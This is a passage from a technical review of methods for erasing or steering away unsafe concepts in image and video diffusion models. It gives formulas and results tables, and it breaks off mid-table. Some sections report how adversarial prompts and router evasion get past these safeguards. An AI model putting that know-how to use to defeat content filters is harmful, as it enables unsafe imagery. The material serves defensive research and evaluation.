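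Fine-grained categories are a harder test. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, erased single kinds of flower and breeds of dog, then checked the other flowers or breeds. Their method, NLCE, weakens the directions that represent the target and adds back part of those that represent its neighbours. It then blanks out any area of the picture where traces of the target remain. GLoCE, which also limits its edits to the relevant part of the picture, is the most useful comparison:

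| Erased class | ESD-x: removed | ESD-x: others kept | GLoCE: removed | GLoCE: others kept | NLCE: removed | NLCE: others kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpine sea holly | 96% | 69.7% | 68% | 78.9% | 100% | 82.1% |
| Camellia | 92% | 63.3% | 8% | 78.6% | 88% | 84.2% |
| Chesapeake Bay retriever | 76% | 49.5% | 16% | 74.5% | 84% | 79.1% |
| Bluetick (a hound) | 88% | 67.1% | 72% | 73.6% | 100% | 75.9% |

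GLoCE lost a fifth or more of the other classes even when it barely erased the target, so confining an edit to part of the picture doesn't by itself protect neighbours. NLCE did better on both counts, removing 93% of the target and keeping 80.3% of the others on average over the four classes. Those figures are just above the thresholds that no method passed in Wang's comparison, but the two tests aren't equivalent. NLCE's test named the class in its prompts and counted every other flower or breed, including distant ones.

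NLCE was less thorough when erasing ten classes at once. It kept about 92% of the other classes but left roughly a quarter of the erased flowers and dogs recognisable. MACE, an older method that retrains the model, removed about 99% of the target classes but kept less than 2% of the rest. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that NLCE may not remove all nudity at its balanced settings, and that stronger settings reduce image quality.

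In *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*, Lee and colleagues (2025) combine precise targeting with training against attacks. They show that changing only the cross-attention weights, which amounts to adding a linear correction, may be unable to preserve a wide range of other concepts. Their method, CPE, instead adds small nonlinear gates and trains them against inputs optimized to restore the erased concept. In Wang's comparison, CPE removed 99.6% of the target and kept 99.6% of controls, but only 71.9% of neighbours. STEREO kept 54 percentage points fewer neighbours at almost the same level of erasure.

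## Erasing concepts from the weights of video models

An edit to a video model has to suppress the concept in every frame, and it can damage movement as well as appearance. Methods designed for images mostly fail at this when applied unchanged. In *FADE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on the smallest Wan2.1 model (1.3 billion parameters). (This is not the Li team behind AEGIS.) They erased everyday objects, such as churches and parachutes, and used a classifier to score every frame for the erased object. Object accuracy below is the average of these scores, and they measured FVD on ordinary prompts.

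| Method | FVD | Object accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Wan2.1 | 147.3 | 77.8% |
| UCE | 181.2 | 71.6% |
| ESD-x | 220.7 | 66.4% |
| ESD-u | 253.9 | 63.5% |
| MACE | 210.1 | 54.0% |

Even MACE, the most effective of the four methods, removed less than a third of the concept, and FVD rose by 23% to 72%. Wan still has the cross-attention layers that UCE and ESD-x edit, so a missing pathway from text to picture can't fully explain the weak erasure. Settings chosen for image models may be part of the explanation.

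With some adaptation, UCE can erase a concept from a video model, but it lowers the quality of the clips. In *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector*, Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues (2025) tested eight settings of UCE on the text encoder of an older model, ZeroScopeT2V. The unedited model produced unsafe clips for 51.5% of sexual prompts, with an FVD of about 61. The best setting cut this rate to 8.9% and raised FVD to 103. Three settings stopped every unsafe clip but raised FVD to between 463 and 487.

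### Fine-tuning on enriched prompts

T2VUnlearning, from Ye and colleagues, starts from the ESD objective with velocity in place of noise. It leaves the original weights alone and trains small linear adapters, one after each attention layer. The training loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{ESD}} + \alpha L_{\text{mask}} + \beta L_{\text{preserve}}$$

For the first part, a language model writes long, detailed prompts that contain the concept. This is meant to fix the earlier failure with beagles on a grassy lawn, and it matches how people use video models, since they often enter long prompts written by a language model. But a video model that learns to avoid "a beagle dog running on a grassy lawn" may also lose the ability to generate lawns.

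The mask is there to prevent this. CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo have no cross-attention, but their joint attention layers still record how strongly each patch of video responds to each word. Ye and colleagues average these values for the concept's name and apply a threshold, which gives a mask $M$ that is 1 where the beagle is and 0 elsewhere. If $o^l$ is the output of the adapter at layer $l$, and there are $n$ layers, the penalty is

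$$L_{\text{mask}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\|o^l \odot (1-M)\|^2$$

Anything the adapter does outside the masked area adds to the loss. This idea comes from Receler, but Ye and colleagues did not adopt Receler's adversarial training. The last part of the loss, $L_{\text{preserve}}$, is meant to preserve a single related concept, such as "person" when the target is nudity.

On HunyuanVideo, the share of frames with nudity fell from 78.08% to 12.73%. The object score, a VBench measure of whether the requested object appears, fell only from 88.57 to 87.00. Ye and colleagues also removed parts of the method and varied the erasure strength $\eta$, which was 3 in the full version:

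| Version | Frames with nudity | Object score |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited HunyuanVideo | 78.08% | 88.57 |
| Full method | 12.73% | 87.00 |
| Without enriched prompts | 50.69% | 86.23 |
| Without the mask | 0.45% | 81.84 |
| Without the preservation loss | 8.37% | 68.37 |
| Strength raised to 7 | 1.22% | 73.52 |

The enriched prompts removed a great deal of nudity without lowering the object score. Reducing nudity further, from 12.73% to almost nothing, did lower quality, by an amount that depended on the method. Dropping the mask left less nudity and a higher object score than raising the strength to 7. Someone who mainly wants to remove nudity might reasonably prefer the version without a mask.

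The main result probably overstates the method's effectiveness somewhat, because the HunyuanVideo test prompts came from the same kind of automatic rewriting as the training prompts. The test also had only 50 prompts. On Ring-A-Bell's prompts, the share of frames containing nudity fell from 69.85% to 20.71%.

Erasing objects did much more harm. Ye and colleagues erased one of ten classes at a time from CogVideoX-2B. A classifier's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 7.6% on the erased class, but it also fell from 78.4% to 54.0% on the other nine. They had switched off the preservation loss for CogVideoX, so some of this damage may be avoidable. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, and Chen and Feng both saw T2VUnlearning remove a whole person when it should have removed only the nudity.

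### A refusal vector from five pairs of prompts

Facchiano's team avoided training altogether. They wrote five pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a naked woman in warm sunlight and a woman in warm sunlight. They ran both prompts of each pair through the model, subtracted the activations at a chosen layer, and averaged the five differences. The result is the refusal vector $r$. The edit removes from any activation $x$ the part that points along $r$:

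$$\tilde{x} = x - \lambda\,\frac{\langle x, r\rangle}{\|r\|^2}\,r$$

Suppose $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1, and $x = (2, 1)$. The inner product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so with $\lambda = 1$ the edit subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The new activation is perpendicular to $r$. An activation already perpendicular to $r$ doesn't change.

Since this is a linear operation, it can go straight into the next layer's weights:

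$$\tilde{W} = W\left(I - \lambda\,\frac{r r^\top}{\|r\|^2}\right)$$

Generation takes no longer than before, and there is no separate module for a user to delete, which makes the method attractive for open-weight models.

The raw vector for nudity may also contain part of the concept "woman" or "man". Facchiano and colleagues therefore restrict it to a smaller subspace, chosen to contain what varies among the five differences but not among about 1,000 neutral prompts. This cut the share of unsafe clips on pornographic prompts from 18.0% to 13.4%. Their explanation of why it works seems incomplete, because the best results came from a subspace of 100 directions, while the five differences, once centred on their average, span at most four. According to the published formula, nearly all of the 100 directions must come from the neutral prompts.

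Averaged over five unsafe categories, the share of unsafe clips fell from 48.9% to 12.6% on Open-Sora and from 68.1% to 9.9% on ZeroScopeT2V. The abstract gives these reductions as "36.3%" and "58.2%", which are percentage points. FVD changed little, from 164.5 to 160.4 on Open-Sora and from 69.4 to 69.0 on ZeroScopeT2V.

Combining vectors was harder. With five in one model, the share of unsafe clips in the copyright category fell from 69% to 8%, and FVD rose from 202 to 245. For dangerous actions, one vector cut the unsafe share from 45.5% to 14.5% and raised FVD from 221 to 273. Five vectors cut the share to 10.9% but raised FVD to 579.

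The method did worse when other teams tested it. On Wan2.1, Li and colleagues found that it reduced object accuracy only from 77.8% to 60.1% and raised FVD to 184.9. In Chen and Feng's tests, it left the target in most frames. Li's team attribute its poor results on Wan to the architecture. The refusal vector suited Open-Sora, whose blocks have separate feed-forward layers for text and video. Wan has a single feed-forward layer per block, which processes only video tokens, so an edit there disturbs every prompt. In the team's pilot runs, such edits produced over-sharpened, static textures and worse motion, though they give no measurements.

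### When a concept returns partway through a clip

In a video, an erased concept can disappear from most frames and then come back for a few. An average over the clip nearly hides this. Li and colleagues therefore also measure the gap between the worst frame and the average. If $s_f$ is the classifier's confidence that frame $f$ shows the concept, and the clip has $F$ frames,

$$\text{gap} = \max_f s_f - \frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F} s_f$$

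If the confidence is 0.9 in four frames of an 81-frame clip and 0 in the rest, the average is 0.04 and the gap between the peak and the average is 0.86. A clip that shows the concept throughout has a gap of zero, so the gap is useful only together with the average.

Fan and colleagues measured something similar on Open-Sora. Among clips whose first tenth was free of the erased concept, they counted how many showed it later. On detailed nudity prompts, the share was 7.86% for T2VUnlearning and 7.18% for their own method, EraseAnything++, which applies the erasure to the first frame and then extends it over the clip. Without the second step, the share was 23.57%, which supports their view that attention between frames can bring an erased concept back into a clip that started without it.

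### How FADE works

FADE (Frame-Aware Diffusion Erasure) combines an edit by formula with trained adapters. The formula is close to UCE's. Let $W$ be a matrix that turns text vectors into keys or values, $c_i$ the vector for an erased concept, $a_i$ the vector for its harmless replacement and $p_j$ the vector for a phrase to preserve. The new matrix $W'$ minimises

$$s_e\sum_i\|W'c_i - Wa_i\|^2 + s_p\sum_j\|W'p_j - Wp_j\|^2 + \lambda\|W'-W\|^2$$

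The first term redirects each concept to its replacement, the second protects the preserved phrases, and the third keeps the matrix close to the original. Because every term is quadratic, one matrix inversion gives the exact solution for all the concepts together. *CleanVideo* (2026) describes a similar aim of making the model respond to a concept as it would to a neutral substitute.

A scalar example shows why this step removes the concept only partly. Let $W = 2$, $c = 1$ and $a = 0.5$, so that the output for the concept is 2 and the target is 1. With $s_e = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the values FADE uses, and no preserved phrases, the solution is $W' = 4/3$. The output falls from 2 to about 1.33, two thirds of the way to the target.

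Li and colleagues made two changes for video. They averaged each concept's vector with those for four phrases that describe it in motion, such as "parachute drifting". They also applied the edit at full strength in the early, noisy steps, when the clip's structure forms, and reduced it to a fifth of that strength by the end, when the model refines texture. This stage alone leaves the concepts largely visible.

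The second stage trains one adapter per concept. In each block, the adapter adds a correction to the first feed-forward layer's output:

$$B_0D_0x + B_1\big(\phi(f,t)\odot D_1x\big)$$

The $B$ and $D$ matrices are small. The first part of the correction is the same for every frame. In the second part, a gate $\phi$, which is a network with 290 parameters, adjusts the strength according to the frame's position $f$ and the denoising step $t$. The gate takes the frame's relative position in the clip, so an adapter trained on clips of 5 latent frames also works on clips of 21.

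The adapter's loss has four terms. The main one is the ESD loss, which uses the model from the first stage as its reference. The second averages the error over only the three worst frames, because in pilot runs an average over all frames let several clean frames offset a bad one. The third keeps predictions unchanged on neutral prompts and on prompts for every other erased concept, so that the church adapter, for example, does not also erase parachutes, which have their own adapter. The fourth discourages abrupt changes in the gate from frame to frame, which would cause flicker.

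The third stage decides which adapters to use. FADE compares every token of the prompt with every token of the concept's name and takes the highest similarity, $m$. The adapter's strength is

$$g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(m-\tau)/T}}$$

and FADE skips any adapter whose strength is below 0.05. For "garbage truck", $\tau$ is 0.413 and $T$ is 0.022. A similarity of 0.457 gives a strength of 0.88, and a similarity of 0.347 gives 0.047, which switches the adapter off.

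Most of the erasure happens in separate files that depend on the router, so users of an open-weight model can run it without them. Only the edit to the keys and values then remains, and it doesn't remove much.

### Results on Wan2.1

Li and colleagues erased 16 concepts from a single copy of Wan2.1: ten kinds of object, five painters' styles and nudity. They left one object, the tench, out of the results because Wan2.1 generates a duck when prompted for a tench. The strongest competing method was the one from *VideoEraser* (2025), which steers the model during generation instead of changing its weights.

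| Method | Object accuracy | FVD |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Wan2.1 | 77.8% | 147.3 |
| T2VUnlearning | 65.7% | 215.8 |
| Refusal vector | 60.1% | 184.9 |
| SAFREE | 52.6% | 213.1 |
| VideoEraser | 15.5% | 203.4 |
| FADE | 4.9% | 158.8 |

FADE was better than all the others on both measures. People who rated the clips without knowing which method produced them gave a similar result, 5 out of 100 for FADE and 15 for VideoEraser.

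Other concepts were harder to erase. The share of frames that NudeNet flagged on the I2P prompts fell from 84% to 19%. Violence fell from 68% to 16%. Average similarity to the five painters' work fell from 90.6 to 35.4, and FVD in that test rose by 16%, twice as much as for objects.

The average VBench score on neutral prompts was 84.22, compared with 84.97 for the unedited model. As in Chen and Feng's tests, the average leaves out the amount of motion, so nearly still clips could score well. In Fan and colleagues' results on Open-Sora, for example, VideoEraser had the best motion smoothness of any method, 99.12, but its score for the amount of motion fell from 57.64 to 19.44.

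Li and colleagues also did not check how erasure affects closely related objects, such as other spaniels when the target is the English springer. In their closest test, they erased 30 celebrities at once. A recognition program then identified the erased celebrities in 6.4% of frames, down from 88.6%, and ten celebrities who were not erased in 86.1%, down from 90.8%. The second drop is modest, but it was measured on only ten people.

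### One adapter for everything

The sharpest example of the trade-off comes from a version of FADE in which a single adapter, always active, handled all 16 concepts:

| Version | Object accuracy | Worst-frame gap | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FADE | 4.9% | 2.7 | 158.8 |
| Gate removed | 4.2% | 8.5 | 182.6 |
| Convolution over frames as the gate | 4.5% | – | 254.0 |
| No edit to keys and values | 17.1% | 8.2 | 225.0 |
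| One shared adapter | 1.8% | 0.9 | 729.1 |

The shared adapter erased objects more completely than any other version and had the smallest gap, so it would be the best method in the study on erasure alone. But its FVD was nearly five times the unedited model's.

The last three points of accuracy may not require this much damage. The shared adapter acts on every prompt, even those that don't mention an erased concept, while the full method avoids much of the harm by switching adapters off. A determined user could exploit that selectivity, so the erasure that does less damage here is not the one that is hard to remove.

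Removing the gate slightly improved the average but tripled the worst-frame gap, so the gate's benefit would have been easy to miss from the average alone. Li and colleagues report this gap only for versions of FADE, so its size for other methods is unclear.

Adapters must be switching on for clean prompts more often than the paper suggests, at least in the version without the edit to keys and values. The table gives that version an FVD of 225.0. If most clean prompts activated no adapter, as the paper says, the version would behave almost exactly like the unedited model on those prompts, and its FVD would be close to 147.3. The paper does mention false alarms from words such as "English" in "English springer".

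*ConceptVoid* (2025) erased four categories of unsafe content together, and Facchiano and colleagues combined five refusal vectors. Both came before FADE, though FADE's developers believe it is the first framework to erase multiple concepts from a single text-to-video model. ConceptVoid computes a separate erasure gradient for each category and looks for an update that reduces all the losses at once, while limiting how far the model's predictions may drift. On Open-Sora, 8.7% of frames were unsafe after erasure, and a combined score for objects and consistency was 78.8. Stronger erasure lowered these to 8.1% and 77.6, the usual trade-off between safety and quality. Removing the limit on drift made both results worse, at 15.2% and 76.5, so protecting ordinary output doesn't always weaken erasure.

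### Two verdicts on T2VUnlearning

After erasure with T2VUnlearning, accuracy on the erased objects was 7.6% in its developers' tests and 65.7% in Li's tests. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the two set-ups had little in common.

The developers erased one class at a time from CogVideoX-2B, whereas Li's comparison erased all the classes from one copy of Wan, a model the developers never tested. Their mask relies on layers in which text and video attend to each other jointly, but Wan handles text through separate cross-attention. They chose the erasure strength separately for each model, using 7 for CogVideoX and 3 for nudity on HunyuanVideo. The best layers to edit may differ too. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) argues that the right depth depends on the concept, and that existing methods mostly ignore this.

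T2VUnlearning's weak erasure on Wan seems at least as likely to come from the change of model and settings as from the number of concepts. When Li and colleagues trained a single FADE adapter on 16 concepts, it erased too much, not too little. The Wan result looks more like the method had little effect in the first place. Erasing one concept from Wan with properly tuned settings would help to identify the cause.

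Fan's comparison on Open-Sora can't settle the question because it appears to copy earlier scores for T2VUnlearning rather than measure them again. The nudity rates it lists, 19.73% and 6.97%, are identical to those that Ye and colleagues reported for CogVideoX-2B, and the object and consistency scores are identical to those for HunyuanVideo. The motion scores are new and suggest a loss that the original paper did not measure. The amount of motion fell from 57.64 to 44.72 with T2VUnlearning, compared with 55.83 for EraseAnything++.

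### Larger models and other architectures

Li and colleagues repeated the object test on three more models, keeping the same training settings and recalibrating only the router. The results cover five object classes.

| Model | How text reaches the video | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Rise in FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1, 1.3 billion parameters | Cross-attention | 84.8% | 5.1% | 7.8% |
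| CogVideoX-2B | Joint attention, shared weights | 81.5% | 6.3% | 8.4% |
| Wan2.1, 14 billion parameters | Cross-attention | 90.3% | 7.2% | 13.6% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | Joint attention, separate weights | 72.6% | 9.2% | 17.2% |

FADE works with all three ways of handling text, unlike the image methods and the refusal vector. But it did the least damage on the smallest model, on which the team developed it, and the most on HunyuanVideo-1.5, where it also erased the least.

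CogVideoX's FVD rose by only 8.4%, even though editing the text's keys and values in that model also changes how it processes video. The two versions of Wan suggest that size may matter more. The larger version's FVD rose by 16.1 points, from 118.5 to 134.6, compared with 11.5 points for the small version. The difference is greater in percentage terms partly because the larger version starts from a lower (better) FVD, so a similar absolute change is a larger percentage. Tuning the settings for each model might narrow the difference.

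### Adversarial prompts

FADE resisted attacks better than its rivals, but its attack success rate was not near zero on any of the four tests Li and colleagues ran for nudity on Wan2.1:

| Test | Unedited | Refusal vector | VideoEraser | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 52.18% | 38.73% | 12.35% | 7.42% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 61.34% | 43.62% | 23.48% | 14.57% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 93.26% | 62.58% | 31.47% | 21.63% |
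| P4D | 76.43% | 54.21% | 41.86% | 32.14% |

Surprisingly, UnlearnDiffAtk was the easiest test here, though it was usually among the hardest for image models. It succeeded only about half the time against the unedited model, compared with 100% in most tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the 7.42% partly reflects a weaker attack. FADE stopped fewer than 60% of the P4D attacks that had worked on the unedited model.

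None of the four tests targets FADE's router. An attacker who knew about the router could look for prompts that evoke nudity without resembling its name closely enough to switch on the adapter. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this, and they recommend using FADE with an output filter.

The lower figures for other methods come from easier tests. Facchiano and colleagues ran UnlearnDiffAtk against their refusal vector and found nudity in 4% of frames. They used 100 prompts that had produced no unsafe frames from the edited model before the attack, so the test left out the prompts where the edit was weakest. T2VUnlearning cut nudity on Ring-A-Bell prompts to 2.74% of frames on CogVideoX-5B, but the figure was 20.71% on HunyuanVideo.

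No published study appears to have run full adversarial training on a video generator. *EraseSAE* (2026) cites AdvUnlearn and Receler as examples of adversarial training for image models and describes the extension of concept erasure to video as "nascent". The effect of such training on a video model's quality is therefore unknown, and AdvUnlearn's results on Stable Diffusion are a poor guide to it because simpler image methods did so badly on Wan.

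Open-Sora and several other recent models use a text encoder called T5, whose output for a prompt is about 18 times as large as that of Stable Diffusion's encoder. Fan and colleagues consider this output too large for the repeated search that adversarial preservation uses to find concepts that erasure might damage. AdvUnlearn's search for attacks would have the same problem and would also have to run the video denoiser at every step.

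## Steering a video model while it generates

Steering avoids the expense of training by leaving a model's weights alone and changing its intermediate values while it generates a clip. It takes some extra code and usually a few stored vectors. Anyone who switches it off gets the original model back, but while it is on, it can damage ordinary clips much as a weight edit can. The main methods act on the encoded prompt, the predicted noise, or activations inside the denoiser.

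### Projecting the prompt

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) changes the encoded prompt before it reaches the denoiser. It starts with a list of unsafe keywords, whose vectors span an unsafe subspace. To find the words that pull a prompt towards this subspace, it deletes each word in turn, averages the remaining vectors, and measures the distance from that average to the subspace. It flags a word if the distance after deleting it is more than 1% greater than the average distance after deleting each of the other words.

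Let $P_C$ be the projection onto the unsafe subspace and $P_I$ the projection onto the space spanned by the averages of the shortened prompts. SAFREE replaces the vector $p$ of each flagged word with

$$p_{\text{safe}} = P_I\,(I - P_C)\,p$$

The bracketed term removes the unsafe part of the vector, and $P_I$ then moves the result back towards the meaning of the whole prompt.

The test compares the words of a prompt only with each other, so it can flag a word in a harmless prompt. A second mechanism is meant to limit the damage by using the altered vectors for fewer denoising steps when the projection changes the prompt only a little. But the published formula sets the number of steps to $10 \times \text{sigmoid}(1-\cos)$, where $\cos$ is the similarity between the original and projected prompts, so the number can only vary between 5 and about 9.

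On CogVideoX-5B, SAFREE reduced the share of clips that GPT-4o judged unsafe from 75.75% to 30.30% for sexual prompts and from 80.12% to 59.03% for violent ones. Yoon and colleagues' main quality scores are for images, where the loss was small. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 31.1 and the TIFA score from 80.3 to 79.0.

### Guiding the noise away from a concept

*VideoEraser* describes a method that starts with a similar change to the prompt and then also alters the guidance formula, much as Safe Latent Diffusion does for images. Write $\epsilon_\varnothing$ for the prediction without a prompt, $\epsilon_p$ for the prediction with the adjusted prompt and $\epsilon_e$ for the prediction with the name of the erased concept. The sampler uses

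$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + w\,\big[(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing) - \mu\,(\epsilon_e - \epsilon_\varnothing)\big]$$

If the three predictions are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, with $w = 7.5$ and $\mu = 0.5$, the result is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.2 − 0.15) = 0.575. Without subtracting the 0.15, it would be 1.7. The program sets $\mu$ to zero when $\epsilon_p$ and $\epsilon_e$ are far apart, because the prompt is then probably unrelated to the concept. It uses the same $\mu$ for all frames to avoid flicker, and increases $\mu$ as denoising proceeds so that the clip's composition can form first.

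The developers tested both methods on AnimateDiff, a video model built on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Test on AnimateDiff | No defence | SAFREE | VideoEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased objects recognised | 77.42% | 44.97% | 3.45% |
| Other objects recognised | 71.83% | 44.55% | 60.10% |
| Erased celebrities recognised | 59.60% | 51.80% | 5.00% |
| Other celebrities recognised | 63.33% | 44.93% | 48.27% |
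| Nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk prompts | 55.63% | 41.55% | 10.56% |
| Nudity, MMA-Diffusion | 65.50% | 39.60% | 21.20% |
| Nudity, P4D (151 prompts) | 78.81% | 57.62% | 39.07% |

SAFREE suppressed other objects almost as much as the one it was supposed to remove, and it suppressed other celebrities more than the targeted one. One would expect this from a test that often flags harmless words. VideoEraser was far more selective, but it still lost 12 points on other objects and 15 on other celebrities. The attack prompts came from fixed public lists written for image models and were not tailored to either defence.

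Lowering VideoEraser's threshold for flagging words can reduce recognition of other objects much more than it improves erasure. When garbage trucks were erased, a threshold of 1% left 3.86% of them recognisable, and recognition of other objects was 58.73%. A threshold of 0.1% reduced those figures to 3.45% and 18.32%.

Results for VideoEraser on newer models conflict. When its developers erased chain saws from CogVideoX, recognition of chain saws fell from 63.96% to 0.12%, with no loss on other objects. Chen and Feng tested it on the same family of models with five other concepts, including nudity and Van Gogh's style. Only 44.4% of clips passed, and the average VBench score fell by 0.043. With their own steering method, SIRUS, 70.4% passed and the score fell by 0.016. The prompts may explain part of the difference between the two VideoEraser results, because its developers used very short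 ones such as "a video of chain saw". *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* notes that steering can become less stable when prompts are complex.

### One direction in a middle layer

REINS, from Kundu and colleagues, acts inside the denoiser and needs no list of concepts. To calibrate it, the team generated clips from 500 prompts chosen to test safety and had a classifier label each clip safe or unsafe. They recorded the activations at every layer during the first half of denoising and looked for the direction along which the activations depend most on the label. With only two labels, this direction is the difference between the average activations of safe and unsafe clips, so it closely resembles Facchiano's refusal vector.

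Let $h_j$ be the activation vector of video token $j$ at the chosen layer, $\delta$ the safety direction and $\lambda$ the steering strength. During the first half of denoising, REINS calculates

$$\tilde h_j = h_j + \lambda\,\delta, \qquad \hat h = \tilde h \odot \frac{\|h\|_{\text{tok}}}{\|\tilde h\|_{\text{tok}} + \epsilon}$$

Each channel (a position in the activation vector) has its own norm, taken over all the tokens, and $\epsilon$ here is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For example, if a channel holds the values 3 and −4 for two tokens and the steering adds 2 to each, the values become 5 and −2, and their norm rises from 5 to 5.39. Rescaling changes them to 4.64 and −1.86, which restores the original norm. Without this rescaling, strong steering caused oversaturated colours.

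Kundu and colleagues tested REINS on nine models with prompts from two safety benchmarks. In the table, safety is the share of clips the classifier labeled safe. The quality columns show the percentage of comparisons in which an automatic judge chose the steered clip over the unsteered one, so 50 means parity.

| Model | SafeSora: safety | Visual | Motion | SafeWatch: safety | Visual | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
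| CogVideoX-2B | 0.56 → 0.92 | 62.0 | 56.5 | 0.29 → 0.54 | 76.0 | 75.5 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.45 → 0.60 | 54.0 | 52.0 | 0.30 → 0.39 | 56.0 | 42.0 |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | 0.52 → 0.72 | 51.5 | 80.0 | 0.24 → 0.44 | 46.5 | 79.0 |
| Mochi-1 | 0.41 → 0.62 | 49.0 | 52.5 | 0.44 → 0.50 | 55.5 | 48.0 |
| Allegro | 0.51 → 0.65 | 25.5 | 38.5 | 0.32 → 0.43 | 45.5 | 77.0 |
| LTX-Video | 0.75 → 0.99 | 62.5 | 67.0 | 0.46 → 0.74 | 36.0 | 64.5 |
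| CogVideoX-5B, from image | 0.47 → 0.70 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 0.08 → 0.30 | 59.0 | 53.0 |
| LTX-Video, from image | 0.50 → 0.77 | 12.0 | 50.0 | 0.06 → 0.58 | 38.0 | 64.0 |
| Wan2.2-5B, from image | 0.44 → 0.65 | 13.0 | 21.0 | 0.03 → 0.18 | 14.0 | 54.5 |
| Mean | 0.51 → 0.74 | 38.9 | 49.2 | 0.25 → 0.46 | 47.4 | 61.9 |

Steering improved safety on every model, by an average of 0.22 on SafeSora and 0.21 on SafeWatch, but more than half the clips on SafeWatch were still unsafe.

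The paper's claim that "quality is preserved" is fair for some of these models and wrong for others. On SafeSora, the six models that work from text alone had an average visual win rate of 50.8%, almost exactly parity, although Allegro's was only 25.5%. The three models that animate a supplied image averaged 15.0%. Motion scored better, with win rates of at least 50% on six of the nine models. Win rates don't show how large the differences are. The judge may have preferred the original 88% of the time because the steered clips were slightly blurred or because they were ruined.

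A more serious limitation is that the quality scores come from safety-benchmark prompts rather than harmless ones. When a prompt asks for something violent, the steered clip shows a different scene, and the judge may rate it higher simply because of what it shows. VideoEraser raised an automatic aesthetic score from 58.24 to 78.00 on prompts for explicit content but lowered it from 88.24 to 83.02 on prompts for objects, which suggests that this happens. Kundu and colleagues themselves suggest that REINS improved motion on SafeWatch partly because the unsteered clips often moved incoherently.

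Clean inputs matter especially for REINS because it adds the same direction whatever the prompt is. A request for a birthday party is steered the same way as a request for a stabbing. Several steering methods for image generators try to avoid this. *SHIFT* (2026) steers only when the prompt is related to the concept, and *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026) also makes the intervention conditional to protect harmless pictures. *RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removes part of the overlap between the steering direction and concepts worth keeping. Removing all of the overlap can weaken erasure, so the method still has to trade erasure against preserving those concepts.

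Kundu and colleagues also tested REINS on Wan2.1 with 500 adversarial prompts from MMA-Diffusion. It raised the safety rate from 0.42 to 0.79, a larger gain than on ordinary SafeSora prompts (0.52 to 0.72). A prompt filter raised the rate by 0.15 on the ordinary prompts and by 0.19 on the adversarial ones, which doesn't support their claim that the filter's safety rate "collapses" under the attack. REINS did better than the filter in both tests, though nobody had optimised the attack prompts against REINS.

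### When a ruined clip counts as safe

Kundu and colleagues applied the same steering strength at different depths of the network and found that the choice of layer was critical. Steering early layers had little effect on safety. Steering layers about halfway through raised the safety rate and kept quality close to the original. Steering late layers raised the safety rate to 1.0, but only because generation collapsed and the clips no longer showed anything coherent that the classifier could flag as unsafe.

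This is the video equivalent of the generator that returns a grey image for every prompt. Choosing by safety rate alone would have led to one of the worst layers. The team instead chose the layer with the highest safety rate among those that kept visual and motion quality within a set tolerance.

Late layers also looked promising because the link between activations and safety labels grew stronger with depth, which makes them useful for detecting unsafe clips. Steering there seems to work poorly, however. Kundu and colleagues suggest that too few layers remain to carry the change through, but that would explain a weak effect better than a collapse. Perhaps a change so close to the output goes almost directly into the prediction, before later layers can turn it into a plausible alternative scene. The experiment used one fixed strength throughout, so gentler steering might have worked in late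 layers too.

CLEAR, the method in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, steers the text encoder at a layer it chooses for each concept. When it erased French horns from Wan2.2-5B, the share of frames that showed one fell from 70.4% to 7.8%. The best earlier method reduced it to 26.8%.

Steering the noisy latent itself failed. Kundu and colleagues adapted a method that adds a direction to the latent after each denoising step. At strengths up to 5 it made no visible difference, and at 25 and above the clips turned into noise or a single colour. At 10, the strength they used for the comparison, the safety score on ordinary prompts was 0.49, slightly below the undefended model's 0.52, and the visual win rate was 12.5%.

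A collapse of the whole clip is easy to notice, but a partial collapse may not be. For example, T2VUnlearning removed the person along with the nudity.

### Regulating cross-attention

Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCA*, compared 128 adversarial prompts with 128 clean ones and found that the two groups produced different cross-attention patterns. The difference grew as denoising proceeded and was largest in deep layers. Their defence, SafeCA, therefore records the normal range of attention on clean prompts and weakens any word that goes beyond it. For each word it calculates a gate $G$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the word's key and value by it:

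$$\tilde K = K \odot G, \qquad \tilde V = V \odot G$$

The gate is the product of three factors. The first is $\exp(-\gamma\,[z-\tau]_+)$, where $z$ is how many standard deviations attention is above the clean average, $\tau$ is a threshold and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. At the paper's setting of $\gamma = 0.7$, a word with $z = 3$ and $\tau = 1$ keeps about a quarter of its strength. The second factor caps attention at 0.2 standard deviations above the average. The third slightly weakens all the words if the overall pattern is unusual.

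The cap is so low that SafeCA must affect many clean prompts. If attention values on clean prompts are normally distributed, about 42% of them exceed the cap.

Liang and colleagues tested five kinds of attack. Without a defence, the attack success rate ranged from 25.56% to 61.07%, and SafeCA reduced it to between 9.51% and 24.33%. Human judges gave similar results. The attackers could only submit prompts, so the figures don't cover attackers who can study the gates and search for a way around them.

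The team also compared SafeCA with other defences, including T2VShield, which rewrites prompts and inspects finished clips. The last three columns come from 100 clean prompts:

| Defence | ASR, T2VSafetyBench | ASR, SafeWatch | Semantic distance | Structural similarity | Change between frames |
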